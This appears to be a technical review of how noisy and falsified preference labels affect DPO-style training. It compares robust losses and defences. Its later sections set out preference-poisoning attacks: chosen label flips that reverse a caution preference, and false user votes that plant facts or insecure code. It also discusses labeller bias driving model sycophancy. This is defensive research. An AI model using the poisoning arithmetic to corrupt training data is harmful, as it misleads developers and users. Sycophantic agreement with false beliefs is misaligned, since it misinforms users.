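A diagnostic run in *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with overfitting of this kind. The run used DPO to train Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, for three passes over a dataset of safety preferences. As training went on, a small share of the pairs in each batch came to supply most of the gradient, while accuracy on held-out pairs stalled or fell.

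### How fast performance falls

Im and Li's theory predicts that a model can tolerate a lot of noise if the task is easy and training is short. They represent prompts as points clustered around two directions, with one answer preferred in the first cluster and the opposite answer in the second. Early training moves the model roughly along the difference between the clusters' averages. Random flips shorten this difference but don't turn it, just as they shorten a steering vector. With N training examples, the model's error stays close to zero until the flip rate comes within about

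$$\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$$

of one half, leaving out a constant. Here γ measures how tightly the points cluster. Near a flip rate of one half, the error climbs in almost a straight line towards 50%. The theorem applies only while the training loss is still near its starting value, so it doesn't cover a model that has had time to memorise wrong labels.

Im and Li tested the prediction by fully fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on two of Anthropic's evaluation datasets, with flip rates from 0 to 50%. The distance between the average embeddings of the two classes was 5.1 for the dataset on "desire to remove safety precautions" and 18.3 for the one on "willingness to make acausal trades". Accuracy held up to a higher flip rate on the better-separated dataset, whether the loss was DPO, IPO or SLiC. The instruction-tuned version of the model separated the classes more widely and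 was more robust, while a 3-billion-parameter model separated them less and was less robust. A developer can easily measure this distance before training, and a small distance is a warning sign that the model will be less robust to label noise.

Open-ended dialogue is a harder task. Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's HH dataset, about 170,000 dialogues with preference labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured how often the trained policy's implied rewards agreed with the labels about which response in a test pair was better.

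| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy of DPO on HH (%) | 63.6 | 62.3 | 61.3 | 58.5 | 55.2 |

The true decline is probably steeper, because the test labels contain errors too. Im and Li cite an estimate that 25 to 30% of HH's labels are noise. If a quarter of the test labels were wrong at random, a perfect model would score only 75%, and DPO's fall from 63.6% to 55.2% would correspond to a fall from 77% to 60% on correct labels. The 40% figure also understates the noise in training. If 25% of the training labels were already wrong, flipping 40% at random would leave 45% wrong, close to the 50% at which labels carry no information.

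Ranking accuracy can also stay high while the model's own responses get much worse. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, trained Pythia-1B on HH_Golden, a version of HH whose preferred and rejected responses are much easier to tell apart. They made the flips depend on the text, as described below. With 10% of labels flipped, DPO still ranked 93.5% of test pairs correctly, down from 98.9%. But its win rate, the share of prompts on which its response beat the starting model's, fell from 87% to 34%, so training had made the model worse. Win rates can be erratic, though. On UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, DPO's win rate fell from 67% to 56% as flips rose to 20%, then went back up to 64% at 40%.

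### Two corrections to the DPO loss

The simplest corrections combine two versions of the DPO loss. Write L(w,l) for the loss with the label as recorded, and L(l,w) for the loss with the label reversed. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Chowdhury and colleagues credit to Eric Mitchell, averages them. Chowdhury and colleagues' own method, robust DPO (rDPO), subtracts one from the other:

$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)L(w,l) + \varepsilon L(l,w), \qquad L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)L(w,l) - \varepsilon L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

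If the policy ranks a pair as the label does, with a margin of 1, and ε = 0.2, then L(w,l) is 0.31 and L(l,w) is 1.31. The cDPO loss is about 0.51 and the rDPO loss is about −0.02. The rDPO loss can be negative for a single label because it only has to equal the clean-label DPO loss on average. If noise had flipped the label, the rDPO loss would be 1.65. Averaging −0.02 and 1.65 with weights of 80% and 20% gives 0.31, the DPO loss for the clean label. This equality holds at every margin and for every ε below one half.

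Because L(l,w) is always L(w,l) + z, the two losses also have a simpler form:

$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = L(w,l) + \varepsilon z, \qquad L_{\text{rDPO}} = L(w,l) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,z$$

cDPO penalizes large margins. At ε = 0.2, its loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39 and rises beyond that, which keeps the margin on a single label from growing without limit. On a large noisy dataset, however, the noise already shrinks the learned score gaps, and cDPO shrinks them again. A true gap of 1 becomes 0.57 under DPO and 0.34 under cDPO.

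rDPO rewards a large margin, which exactly undoes the shrinkage when there are many labels. On a single label, its loss has no minimum and falls forever as the margin grows. If the label is wrong, rDPO pushes harder in the wrong direction than DPO does, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge. It relies on the correct labels outnumbering the wrong ones.

Another option is to put the slips into the predicted probability itself and use the loss

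$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(z) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-z)\big]$$

With unlimited data, the same policy minimizes both this loss and the clean DPO loss. Xu and colleagues prove this and build their method on it. The loss is still biased, as Chowdhury and colleagues object, because its average over the random label flips differs from the clean DPO loss.

| Loss (ε = 0.2) | Value at margin 1 | A true gap of 1, learned from unlimited noisy labels | Effect of one label on its pair's margin |
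|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.31 | 0.57 | Pushes it up without limit |
| cDPO | 0.51 | 0.34 | Pulls it to 1.39 |
| rDPO | −0.02 | 1.00 | Pushes it up without limit, harder than DPO |
| Likelihood with flips | 0.45 | 1.00 | Pushes it up without limit, more gently than DPO |

All three corrections assume that every pair has the same known chance ε of a wrong label. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation when it is unknown.

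In their main experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews positively. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward and labelled 10,000 training pairs with a clear difference in sentiment. The researchers then flipped each label with a probability of 40%. After 1,000 training steps on the noisy labels, rDPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while DPO reached 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. The researchers also tested the corrections in RLHF by applying them to the reward model before running PPO. The average reward rose from 0.78 with plain PPO to 0.87 with the cDPO-style correction and 0.94 with the rDPO-style correction.

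This experiment suits rDPO because the flips were uniform and the task was easy. On HH, with an assumed flip rate of 10%, rDPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate over its starting model by 51%, DPO by 46% and cDPO by 39%. cDPO's poor results make sense if its second round of shrinkage hurts more than its protection against overfitting helps.

### Giving suspicious labels less weight

Once a policy has learned the general pattern in the labels, a label that strongly contradicts the policy is more likely than most to be wrong. Uniform corrections don't use this information, and DPO weights pairs in the wrong direction by giving the most weight to those with such labels.

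#### Dr. DPO and DPO-PRO

Wu and colleagues' method, Dr. DPO, replaces the average of the losses with

$$-\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-L(w,l)/\beta'}\big]$$

Dr. DPO multiplies each pair's DPO gradient by a weight proportional to e^(−L/β′). At the default β′ = 1, this weight is proportional to p, the probability that the policy gives to the recorded order. A pair whose label the policy strongly contradicts (p = 0.05) counts almost twice as much in DPO's gradient as a pair on which the policy is undecided (p = 0.5), but only about a fifth as much in Dr. DPO's. A smaller β′ discounts contradicted pairs more steeply, and Wu and colleagues found that noisier data called for a smaller β′.

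Wu and colleagues' formula picks the reweighting of the data with the lowest loss, although they describe it as optimising against the worst case, in the tradition of distributionally robust optimisation. That approach trains on whichever dataset within some distance of the real one has the highest loss. In their toy example, a clean pair has a loss of 0.1 and a flipped pair a loss of 1.0, and at β′ = 0.1 the clean pair gets practically all the weight, whereas a true worst case would favour the flipped pair. The formula is sensible for wrong labels, but it also reduces the weight of correct labels that the model fits poorly.

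On HH with 40% of labels flipped, Dr. DPO raised Pythia-2.8B's ranking accuracy from DPO's 55.2% to 58.8%. Its responses beat the dataset's preferred responses in 61.7% of GPT-4's comparisons, compared with 49.0% for DPO. With no added flips, Dr. DPO's win rate was lower, at 56.7%. Extra noise shouldn't improve a model, so part of the win-rate gain at 40% may be chance.

*DPO-PRO* considers the worst case over the preference probabilities instead of the whole dataset. In a simple version of this idea, the true probability may lie anywhere within δ of the recorded one. The worst probability in that range adds δ|z| to the loss, which penalizes confident rankings that the labels don't firmly support. *DPO-PRO* similarly describes its objective as DPO with a penalty on overconfidence when the preference signal is weak. It reports better robustness than earlier DPO variants on standard benchmarks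 and a public health task.

#### RE-PO

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RE-PO*, estimate the chance that each label is correct. An earlier version of the paper, *Robust Preference Optimization* (2025), sets out the method, which alternates between two steps. The first step combines the annotator's estimated reliability η with the policy's probability p for the recorded order:

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

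For an annotator who is right 80% of the time, w is 0.97 if the policy gives the recorded order a 90% probability, and 0.31 if the policy gives that order a 10% probability. The second step trains the policy on w L(w,l) + (1 − w) L(l,w), which is conservative DPO with a separate flip rate for each label. When w is below one half, the loss gives more weight to the reversed label than to the recorded one. The annotator's new reliability estimate is the average of w over their labels.

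Cao and colleagues prove that these steps find each annotator's true reliability if the policy's probabilities are already perfectly calibrated. This requirement is circular because a developer with such a policy would hardly need the labels. The method also assumes one collective preference, so it treats a minority's sincere view as an error. It raised win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark by up to 7.0% when added to four existing methods, including DPO and IPO, and applied to Mistral and Llama 3 models. Cao and colleagues wrote in the paper's first version that it "consistently" improved the existing methods, but used "generally" in the published abstract.

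#### FA-DPO

Xu and colleagues' flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO) uses the content of each pair to estimate the probability that its label was flipped. A small logistic model makes this estimate from the responses' lengths, their predictability under the policy, and the policy's implied rewards. The estimate replaces the fixed ε in the likelihood that accounts for flips. Training alternates between updating the logistic model and updating the policy. If the estimated flip probability for a pair exceeds one half, the policy update for that pair reverses direction.

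To test FA-DPO, the researchers scored the pairs with another randomly initialised logistic model of text features and flipped the labels of those that scored high enough. On Llama-3.1-8B and UltraFeedback, with 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO ranked 78.9% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 65.0% for DPO and 64.0% for rDPO, so rDPO's uniform correction did not help. In the HH_Golden experiment, FA-DPO's win rate over the starting model was still 88.9% with 10% of labels flipped. These are the largest gains in accuracy from any of these methods, but the test favoured FA-DPO because the flips followed a fixed rule and the method fitted a model of the same general form as the one that produced them.

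#### CompassDPO

Liu and colleagues' method, CompassDPO, limits how much any pair can affect an update. For the first 30% of training, it keeps the direction of every label as given. After that, it finds the pairs in each batch whose labels the policy contradicts most strongly and mixes some of the loss for the reversed label into theirs. The average share of reversed loss in a batch cannot exceed 30%. CompassDPO also reduces losses above the batch's 70th percentile part of the way to that level.

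The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences. With 30% of labels flipped, an automatic judge rated 22% of CompassDPO's responses to harmful prompts as unsafe, compared with 69% for DPO. CompassDPO performed worse when its reversals started from the first step, because the policy's early rankings were too unreliable to guide corrections.

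#### Semi-DPO

A related approach comes from image generation, where one image may be prettier and another may match the prompt better, yet a dataset often records only a single winner. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, treat pairs with such conflicts as unlabelled. Their method, Semi-DPO, first trains on pairs where the same image is better on each quality. It then uses the resulting model to label the conflicting pairs, trains on those labels too, and repeats the process. They report state-of-the-art results without extra human labels. The risk is that the model labels conflicting pairs based on what it learned from the pairs without conflicts, when the right label may depend on what the user cares about.

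#### Comparing the gains

The table compares these methods at the highest flip rate in each experiment. The last column gives the result of each paper's proposed method.

| Experiment | Measure | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues: film reviews, 40% flipped | Average reward (higher is better) | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.99 (rDPO) |
| Wu and colleagues: HH, 40% flipped | Ranking accuracy, % | 55.2 | 55.3 | 57.1 | 58.8 (Dr. DPO) |
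| Liu and colleagues: PKU-SafeRLHF, 30% flipped | Unsafe responses, % (lower is better) | 69.1 | 71.3 | 65.7 | 22.1 (CompassDPO) |
| Xu and colleagues: UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B, 40% flipped by content | Ranking accuracy, % | 65.0 | 65.7 | 64.0 | 78.9 (FA-DPO) |

Each proposed method predictably performs best in its own paper, so results from other researchers' experiments are a better check. Dr. DPO did well in Liu and colleagues' test, cutting unsafe responses to 32%, far below DPO's rate. rDPO's near-perfect result on film reviews did not carry over to the other datasets.

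A new loss can also improve results without making training more robust to flips. In the CompassDPO experiment, with no added flips, DPO gave unsafe responses 57% of the time and CompassDPO 13%. Adding 30% flips raised DPO's rate by 12 points and CompassDPO's by 9, so most of the difference between them was present without the added flips. Wu and colleagues observe something similar with Dr. DPO on HH and take it as evidence that the original labels contain errors. That could be right, but the new losses may just train the model more effectively in a single pass.

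### Do artificial flips resemble real errors?

Uniform flips imitate well only the accidental slips of labellers who know the answer. They are just as likely to affect a pair where one response is plainly dangerous as a pair of near-identical summaries, whereas many real disagreements are probably about close pairs. Im and Li's uncertain labels are more realistic in this respect, and they reduced accuracy in much the same way as uniform flips did.

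Xu and colleagues argue that a realistic error rate must depend on the content, since long or difficult responses are harder to judge. But their flips are artificial, and nobody checked them against a record of human mistakes. Their features also ignore the order of the two responses, so the model can learn that people often err when one response is much longer than the other, but it cannot represent a tendency to pick the longer one. That tendency would be an annotator bias, and because the policy learns it too, labels that reflect it would not look suspicious.

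Methods that use the policy to judge the labels work when most labels are right and the wrong ones contradict the general pattern. If the errors form a pattern of their own, these methods may down-weight correct labels that conflict with that pattern. The same can happen if someone chooses which labels to falsify.

The four experiments in the table all generated their label errors by computer. A more realistic test would use pairs that ordinary labellers judged quickly and experts later judged carefully. Researchers could train on the quick labels and see whether a corrected loss recovers the experts' choices.

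### Does the model keep its general abilities?

The experiments with added flips provide little evidence about whether training on noisy labels makes a model lose abilities it had before. They mostly measure how well the model ranks pairs, how often a judge prefers its responses, or how safe those responses are. Wu and colleagues come closest to a wider test. They trained models with 40% of labels flipped and compared them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories, where GPT-4 preferred Dr. DPO's answers to DPO's. But this compares two tuned models with each other, not with the starting model, so it doesn't show whether either lost abilities.

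Among the tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, CompassDPO had the highest MT-Bench score and a competitive score on MMLU-Pro, a test of exam knowledge. Liu and colleagues do not mention adding flipped labels for this comparison, so it appears to show the method's effect on ordinary labels. They also tried removing the highest-loss pairs from each batch instead of softening their effect. Responses became slightly safer, but both general scores fell and the model refused more harmless requests. The model evidently learns something useful from some of the pairs that look like errors.

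All the tuned models refused many harmless but difficult requests. CompassDPO refused more of them than DPO but fewer than Dr. DPO, so some of its low rate of unsafe responses comes from refusing more often.

In theory, noisy labels could either reduce or increase forgetting. Noise shrinks the learned rewards, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model and should protect its other abilities. But memorising thousands of wrong labels pushes the policy further away, because it has to make large changes that no general rule explains. At 40% flips on HH, Wu and colleagues measured a KL from the reference model of 8.3 nats for DPO and 8.0 for Dr. DPO, so Dr. DPO's advantage didn't come from moving further from that model.

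## What happens when labels are falsified on purpose?

Deliberately chosen label errors can do much more harm than the same number of random ones. Random flips mostly weaken what a policy learns, while an attacker who chooses which labels to flip can reverse what it learns about one subject and leave the rest alone. In an October 2026 experiment, flipping a chosen 30% of the labels moved a simple policy seven times as far in KL divergence from the result with clean labels as flipping a random 30%. The defences that helped most against this attack also distorted training on clean labels. People who can only write prompts and press a feedback button can also have some influence. In tests, false votes made a language model favour false statements in multiple-choice questions without lowering its general knowledge score, but the model rarely asserted those falsehoods in its own words.

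### Why it matters which labels are wrong

Reversing a label adds the margin z to that pair's DPO loss, as the previous section showed. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, work out what this does to a log-linear policy, which scores each response by a weighted sum of fixed features and learns only the weights. Let v be the features of the preferred response minus those of the other. The margin is then a linear function of the weights with slope βv, so a flip changes the pair's gradient by the same vector at every stage of training:

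$$g_{\text{flipped}} - g_{\text{clean}} = \beta v$$

Flips whose vectors point the same way add up, and an attacker who knows the features can calculate the total in advance.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs and responses have two features, accuracy and caution. In 900 pairs, one response is more accurate by one unit and the label favours it. In the other 100, one response is more cautious by one unit and the label favours it. Let β = 1 and let the policy start with no preference within any pair. Each label then pushes the weights by half its vector, so flipping a label subtracts its whole vector from the total.

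| Labels | Push towards accuracy | Push towards caution |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 450 | 50 |
| 100 flipped at random (on average) | 360 | 40 |
| 60 caution labels flipped | 450 | −10 |

The random flips weaken the total push by a fifth but don't change its direction. The 60 chosen flips reverse it, so the policy starts learning to prefer the less cautious response, and a test of accuracy would not reveal the problem. An attacker needs only 51 chosen flips to do this, about 5% of the dataset, whereas random flips would have to reach more than half of all labels.

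Yang and colleagues also prove a minimum number of flips needed to cancel a gradient. If every response's feature vector has length at most 1, each flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β, so cancelling a gradient of length G takes at least G/(2β) flips. For the push of 50 towards caution, the minimum is 25 flips. Cancelling it actually takes 50, because the vectors in the example are only half the maximum length.

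A full language model is not log-linear, so the vector for each flip depends on the current weights and changes during training. This makes the effect of an attack harder to calculate.

### What defences achieve, and what they cost

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, study how to defend against falsified labels. Their attacker can reverse up to K labels anywhere in the dataset but cannot add pairs or rewrite responses. The defender knows K and has the possibly falsified dataset, but has no clean labels to check it against.

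The length of v is the same whichever response the label favours, so a defender can calculate how much harm flipping each pair's label could do, even from falsified data. Hard trimming deletes the K pairs with the longest vectors, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. Soft trimming keeps those pairs but gives the pair with the r-th longest vector a weight of e^(−(K+1−r)/τ). With the main experiment's settings, the weight rises from 0.09 for the longest vector to almost 1 for the K-th longest. The third defence, regularisation, adds a penalty on the squared distance between the policy's parameters and their starting values, and works alone or with trimming.

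Hard trimming comes with a guarantee. Let N be the number of pairs, S the summed lengths of the K longest shifts βv, and δ the longest shift left after trimming. Under any attack within the limit, the average gradient stays within

$$\frac{S + K\delta}{N} + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

of its clean value. The first term covers the loss of correct data and the second covers the flips that survive. But K flips can shift plain DPO's average gradient by at most S/N, which is smaller than the first term alone. The formula therefore gives no reason to prefer trimming to doing nothing, and the researchers don't claim that it ranks the methods. The loss from deleting data may be much smaller in practice than the formula allows, so the case for trimming depends on experiments.

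In the main experiment, a small frozen network turned 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit, into vectors of 384 numbers. The policy learned one weight per number and assigned probabilities to 100 candidate responses instead of writing text. The attacker flipped 30% of the labels, which the researchers call a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. One attack flipped the labels on the pairs with the longest vectors. Another, the targeted attack, chose flips that would reverse what the policy learns from clean labels.

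The table gives the KL divergence between each policy and a policy trained with DPO on clean labels. In the clean column, the trimming methods still use an assumed false-label rate of 30%. The last row shows WDPO, a version of DPO designed for preferences that shift between groups or over time.

| Method | Clean labels | Random flips | Longest vectors flipped | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
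| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Hard trimming | 0.018 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft trimming | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Penalty alone | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Hard trimming with penalty | 0.080 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Hard trimming works well when the attacker flips the longest vectors, because it deletes exactly the false labels. The remaining data is the same as in the clean case, which is why those two columns match and where the clean figure for the combined method comes from. But an attacker with a particular goal has no reason to choose pairs by vector length. Only 42% of the targeted flips were among the deleted pairs, so trimming lowered the share of false labels from 30% to 25%. It also deleted nearly 28,000 correct labels, and the policy ended up further from the clean one than with no defence.

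Against targeted flips, the penalty produced most of the improvement, and trimming added a little. WDPO did slightly better than both, so the paper's proposed methods were not the best on its hardest test. Even on clean labels, the penalty moved the policy further from ordinary DPO than 30% random flips did without any defence. That distance means the policy learned something different, but it doesn't show whether the responses are worse.

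Losses built for random noise did badly on targeted label flips. rDPO and Dr. DPO both ended more than 1.06 from the clean policy, over three times as far as plain DPO. On random flips, however, rDPO had the best result of all, at 0.010.

Part of the gap between random and chosen flips comes from the features. In 22% of the pairs, both responses had identical features, so flipping those labels changed nothing. This is probably because the network processed only the first 256 tokens of each prompt and response combined, and a long Reddit post could use them all, leaving none for the response. Random flips sometimes included these pairs, but an attacker choosing which labels to flip had no reason to pick them.

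The defences look worse against smaller attacks. In a second experiment with 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, the penalty reduced the deviation when the attacker flipped 20% or 30% of labels, but at 5% it made the deviation about twice as large or more. On the Reddit data, for example, DPO's deviation at 5% was 0.015 without the penalty and 0.030 with it. These figures compare only two responses per prompt, so they are not on the same scale as the table. A developer would need to know roughly how large an attack is before deciding whether to defend against it. The researchers saw a similar pattern with a very small neural network on frozen features, but did not fine-tune a language model.

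### Can false votes change what a model states as fact?

In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hilel, Andreas and colleagues attacked a language model with only the access of an ordinary user, who writes prompts and gives a thumbs up or down to the replies. The attacker can't write the replies, so they use prompts that sometimes lead the model to produce a false statement, and upvote it when it does. The experiment tested whether the model would then favour the false statement for all users, in conversations without those prompts.

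The researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of from pairs. In the standard set-up, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker and the rest came from UltraFeedback, which Zephyr had already been trained on. The false content was an invented animal, fake financial headlines, such as one about a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500, or code that skips a security check.

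| False content | Chosen over the correct option, before | After | In open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 5% | 51 to 65% | Almost never at ordinary volumes |
| Financial news | 34% | 81% | Almost never at ordinary volumes |
| Insecure code | 0 to 3% | 53% | 60% |

General knowledge appeared intact in the tests of false facts, where scores on TinyMMLU, a shortened version of the MMLU exam, stayed around 60%. In a separate test where the attacker could write training examples directly, the model picked the false claim 97% of the time, while its TinyMMLU score fell from 63.2% to 62.9%. A benchmark that samples questions across many subjects can show that a model has kept its old knowledge, but it will almost certainly miss one planted falsehood.

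For facts, the effect on open-ended answers was much weaker. With up to 2,000 false votes among 5,000 examples, the model reverted to its original answers on open questions. In a preliminary run with 5,000 false votes among 10,000 examples, false content appeared in 16% of answers. A forced choice only compares the probabilities of two statements. If the false statement's probability rises from one in a million to three in a million while the true statement's stays at two in a million, the choice reverses, but the model will still almost never write either.

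The revised paper, listed for ICLR 2026 as *LLM Hypnosis*, claims in its abstract that preference tuning can make "durable knowledge-level updates". That claim is too strong for facts the model has to state unprompted. The code result is more worrying. Hilel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than overturning what it knows. This fits the formula for the best policy, since training reweights responses the model could already produce.

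The effect was smaller when DPO replaced KTO. The model chose the false option in about 11% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 51% under KTO, and 5% of its open answers contained false content. Hilel and colleagues call the DPO results comparable to KTO's despite this gap. They note that they tested few topics and only open models, and that commercial services may have safeguards they couldn't examine.

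### How many labels would an attacker need?

The number of false votes seems to matter more than their share. In the financial news test, 1,000 false votes gave a success rate of 85% alongside 2,000 honest examples, and still 73% alongside 10,000. Hilel and colleagues suspect that honest votes on other subjects push the model in unrelated directions and so cancel little of the attack. Similarly, in the two-feature example, adding 9,000 more pairs about accuracy would leave the 51 flips just as effective against caution. The revised paper reports the 73% with only 100 false votes among 10,000 honest ones, but the first version gives 1,000, so one false vote in eleven is the safer reading.

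*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports a similar pattern for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger phrase sets off. But its attackers altered pretraining or supervised fine-tuning data, not votes. Steering a whole policy is also harder than planting one claim. In the three-dataset experiment by Yang and colleagues, flipping 5% of labels closed only about a third of the gap to the attacker's target gradient, while flipping 20% closed about three quarters.

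For paid labelling, 20% is a lot. If the roughly 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT had shared the work equally, eight of them would have had to conspire. Targeting one subject takes fewer labels, but not necessarily fewer people, because labellers don't normally choose which pairs they receive. Suppose the developer assigns the 1,000 pairs in the example at random, one labeller to each. A group that does 5% of the work will see about five of the 100 caution pairs, and it would need to do more than half of all the work to reverse what the policy learns about caution. Someone who can edit the finished dataset can flip any label in it. The chosen flips in these experiments therefore represent a dishonest supplier or an intruder much better than a dishonest labeller.

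Public feedback buttons remove that protection, because the person who votes also writes the prompt and so picks the subject. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to deployed systems, includes manipulation of a model's rating option. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) gives an example of hostile users, though they acted through conversation rather than votes. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because trolls had led it to post offensive messages.

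At 30 seconds each, one person could cast 200 false votes in under two hours and 1,000 in a little over eight. Supplying a tenth of all feedback to a service with millions of votes would take far longer. A lone attacker could succeed there only if success depends on the number of false votes rather than their share, and Hilel and colleagues tested that with at most 10,000 honest examples. Obscure subjects are probably the most exposed, because few honest users will vote on them.

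## What happens when labellers share a bias?

The usual remedies for random error don't remove a bias that labellers share. Collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of the bias, which the reward model learns as if it were quality. Training can then turn a slight preference among labellers into a frequent behaviour in the model. If labellers prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief 62% of the time, a model that agreed in 30% of its answers can end up agreeing in 84% of them. It is less certain that this explains the sycophancy of real models, because labellers don't always favour agreement and some open models were already sycophantic before preference training.

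### Why collecting more labels doesn't help

Suppose labellers compare a response that endorses the user's mistaken belief with one that corrects it, and choose the endorsement 62% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, this is a reward gap of log(0.62/0.38), or 0.49, in favour of the endorsement. The margin of error on the gap is about 0.40 with 100 labels and 0.04 with 10,000. The extra labels make the developer more certain that the gap is close to 0.49, when it ought to be negative.

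Majority voting amplifies a shared bias. If five people judge each pair independently and each favours the endorsement 62% of the time, the endorsement wins the vote 72% of the time and the gap almost doubles, to 0.93. Corrections for label noise don't remove the bias either. rDPO recovers the gap that careful labellers would have produced, including any part that comes from their bias.

### Length, tone and formatting

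To measure a bias, researchers need responses of equal quality that differ in one feature. This is difficult for length, because longer answers often contain more useful information, and for formatting, because headings and lists can make an answer easier to use. Whether a confident tone helps or harms depends on whether the answer is right. Labellers' tendency to pick long, tidy or confident answers therefore reflects both bias and sound judgement.

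A small shared bias can have a large effect, as in the example of labellers under stress. If labellers chose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, training at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the model giving the longer answer rather than the shorter one by 7.4. Ziegler and colleagues found a much stronger preference, with labellers choosing copied opening sentences 89% of the time. That corresponds to a reward gap of 2.1, though some of the preference may reflect accuracy.

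These features also make other biases harder to measure. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) warns that a reward model may favour assertiveness, positive sentiment or a lack of hedging regardless of accuracy. Agreeable answers often have all three, so they may score highly because of these features rather than because they agree.

### Familiar phrasing and the loss of variety

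People tend to like what they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that labellers therefore prefer typical text, and that this preference reduces the variety of a tuned model's outputs. They use the reference model's own probability as the measure of how typical a response is, and split the learned reward into two parts (leaving out a noise term):

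$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

Here α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the exponent γ matters. Any γ above 1 moves probability towards answers that were already common. In the three-response example with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, if all three responses are equally good and α equals β, then γ is 2 and the probabilities become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

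The researchers estimated α from 6,874 pairs of responses in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two responses in each pair had the same correctness rating. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 using token probabilities from one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from another. At α = 0.57, a response whose tokens are on average 2.7 times as probable as the other's would win 64% of comparisons.

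This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but equally correct responses can still differ in quality. Typical wording may be clearer, and a preference for clarity is not a bias. The size of the effect on variety is also uncertain, because the fit used the average log-probability per token while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. At β = 0.1, an α of 0.57 would raise the first answer in the example from 50% to 97%. If the responses are 100 tokens long, the equivalent weight on the whole response is 0.0057, which would raise the first answer only to 51%. Long responses can differ by many nats, however, and even at this smaller weight, a response that starts 20 nats ahead of another would triple its odds relative to the other.

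A tuned model may still contain variety that tuning has hidden. Zhang and colleagues asked tuned models for several responses and the probability of each, instead of a single response. In creative writing, this multiplied diversity by 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. When asked to name a US state, models kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. When asked for a distribution, Claude 4 Sonnet gave one close to the frequencies in a pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

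The ICML 2026 abstract of *Verbalized Sampling* gives typicality bias "a central role" in the loss of variety. Other work suggests that the cause varies. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks and finds that a training method's effect on diversity depends on the data used earlier. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model less or more varied than its target. It also notes that the effects of biased preferences persist as the preference dataset grows.

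### How much do labellers favour agreement?

Agreement is often the right response, so a preference for it is a fault only when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, accounted for this when examining three datasets of human choices. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to score each response from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The table shows how often the preferred response scored higher or lower than the other, with the gap in percentage points.

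| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, labellers chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was harmless. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH and Chatbot Arena.

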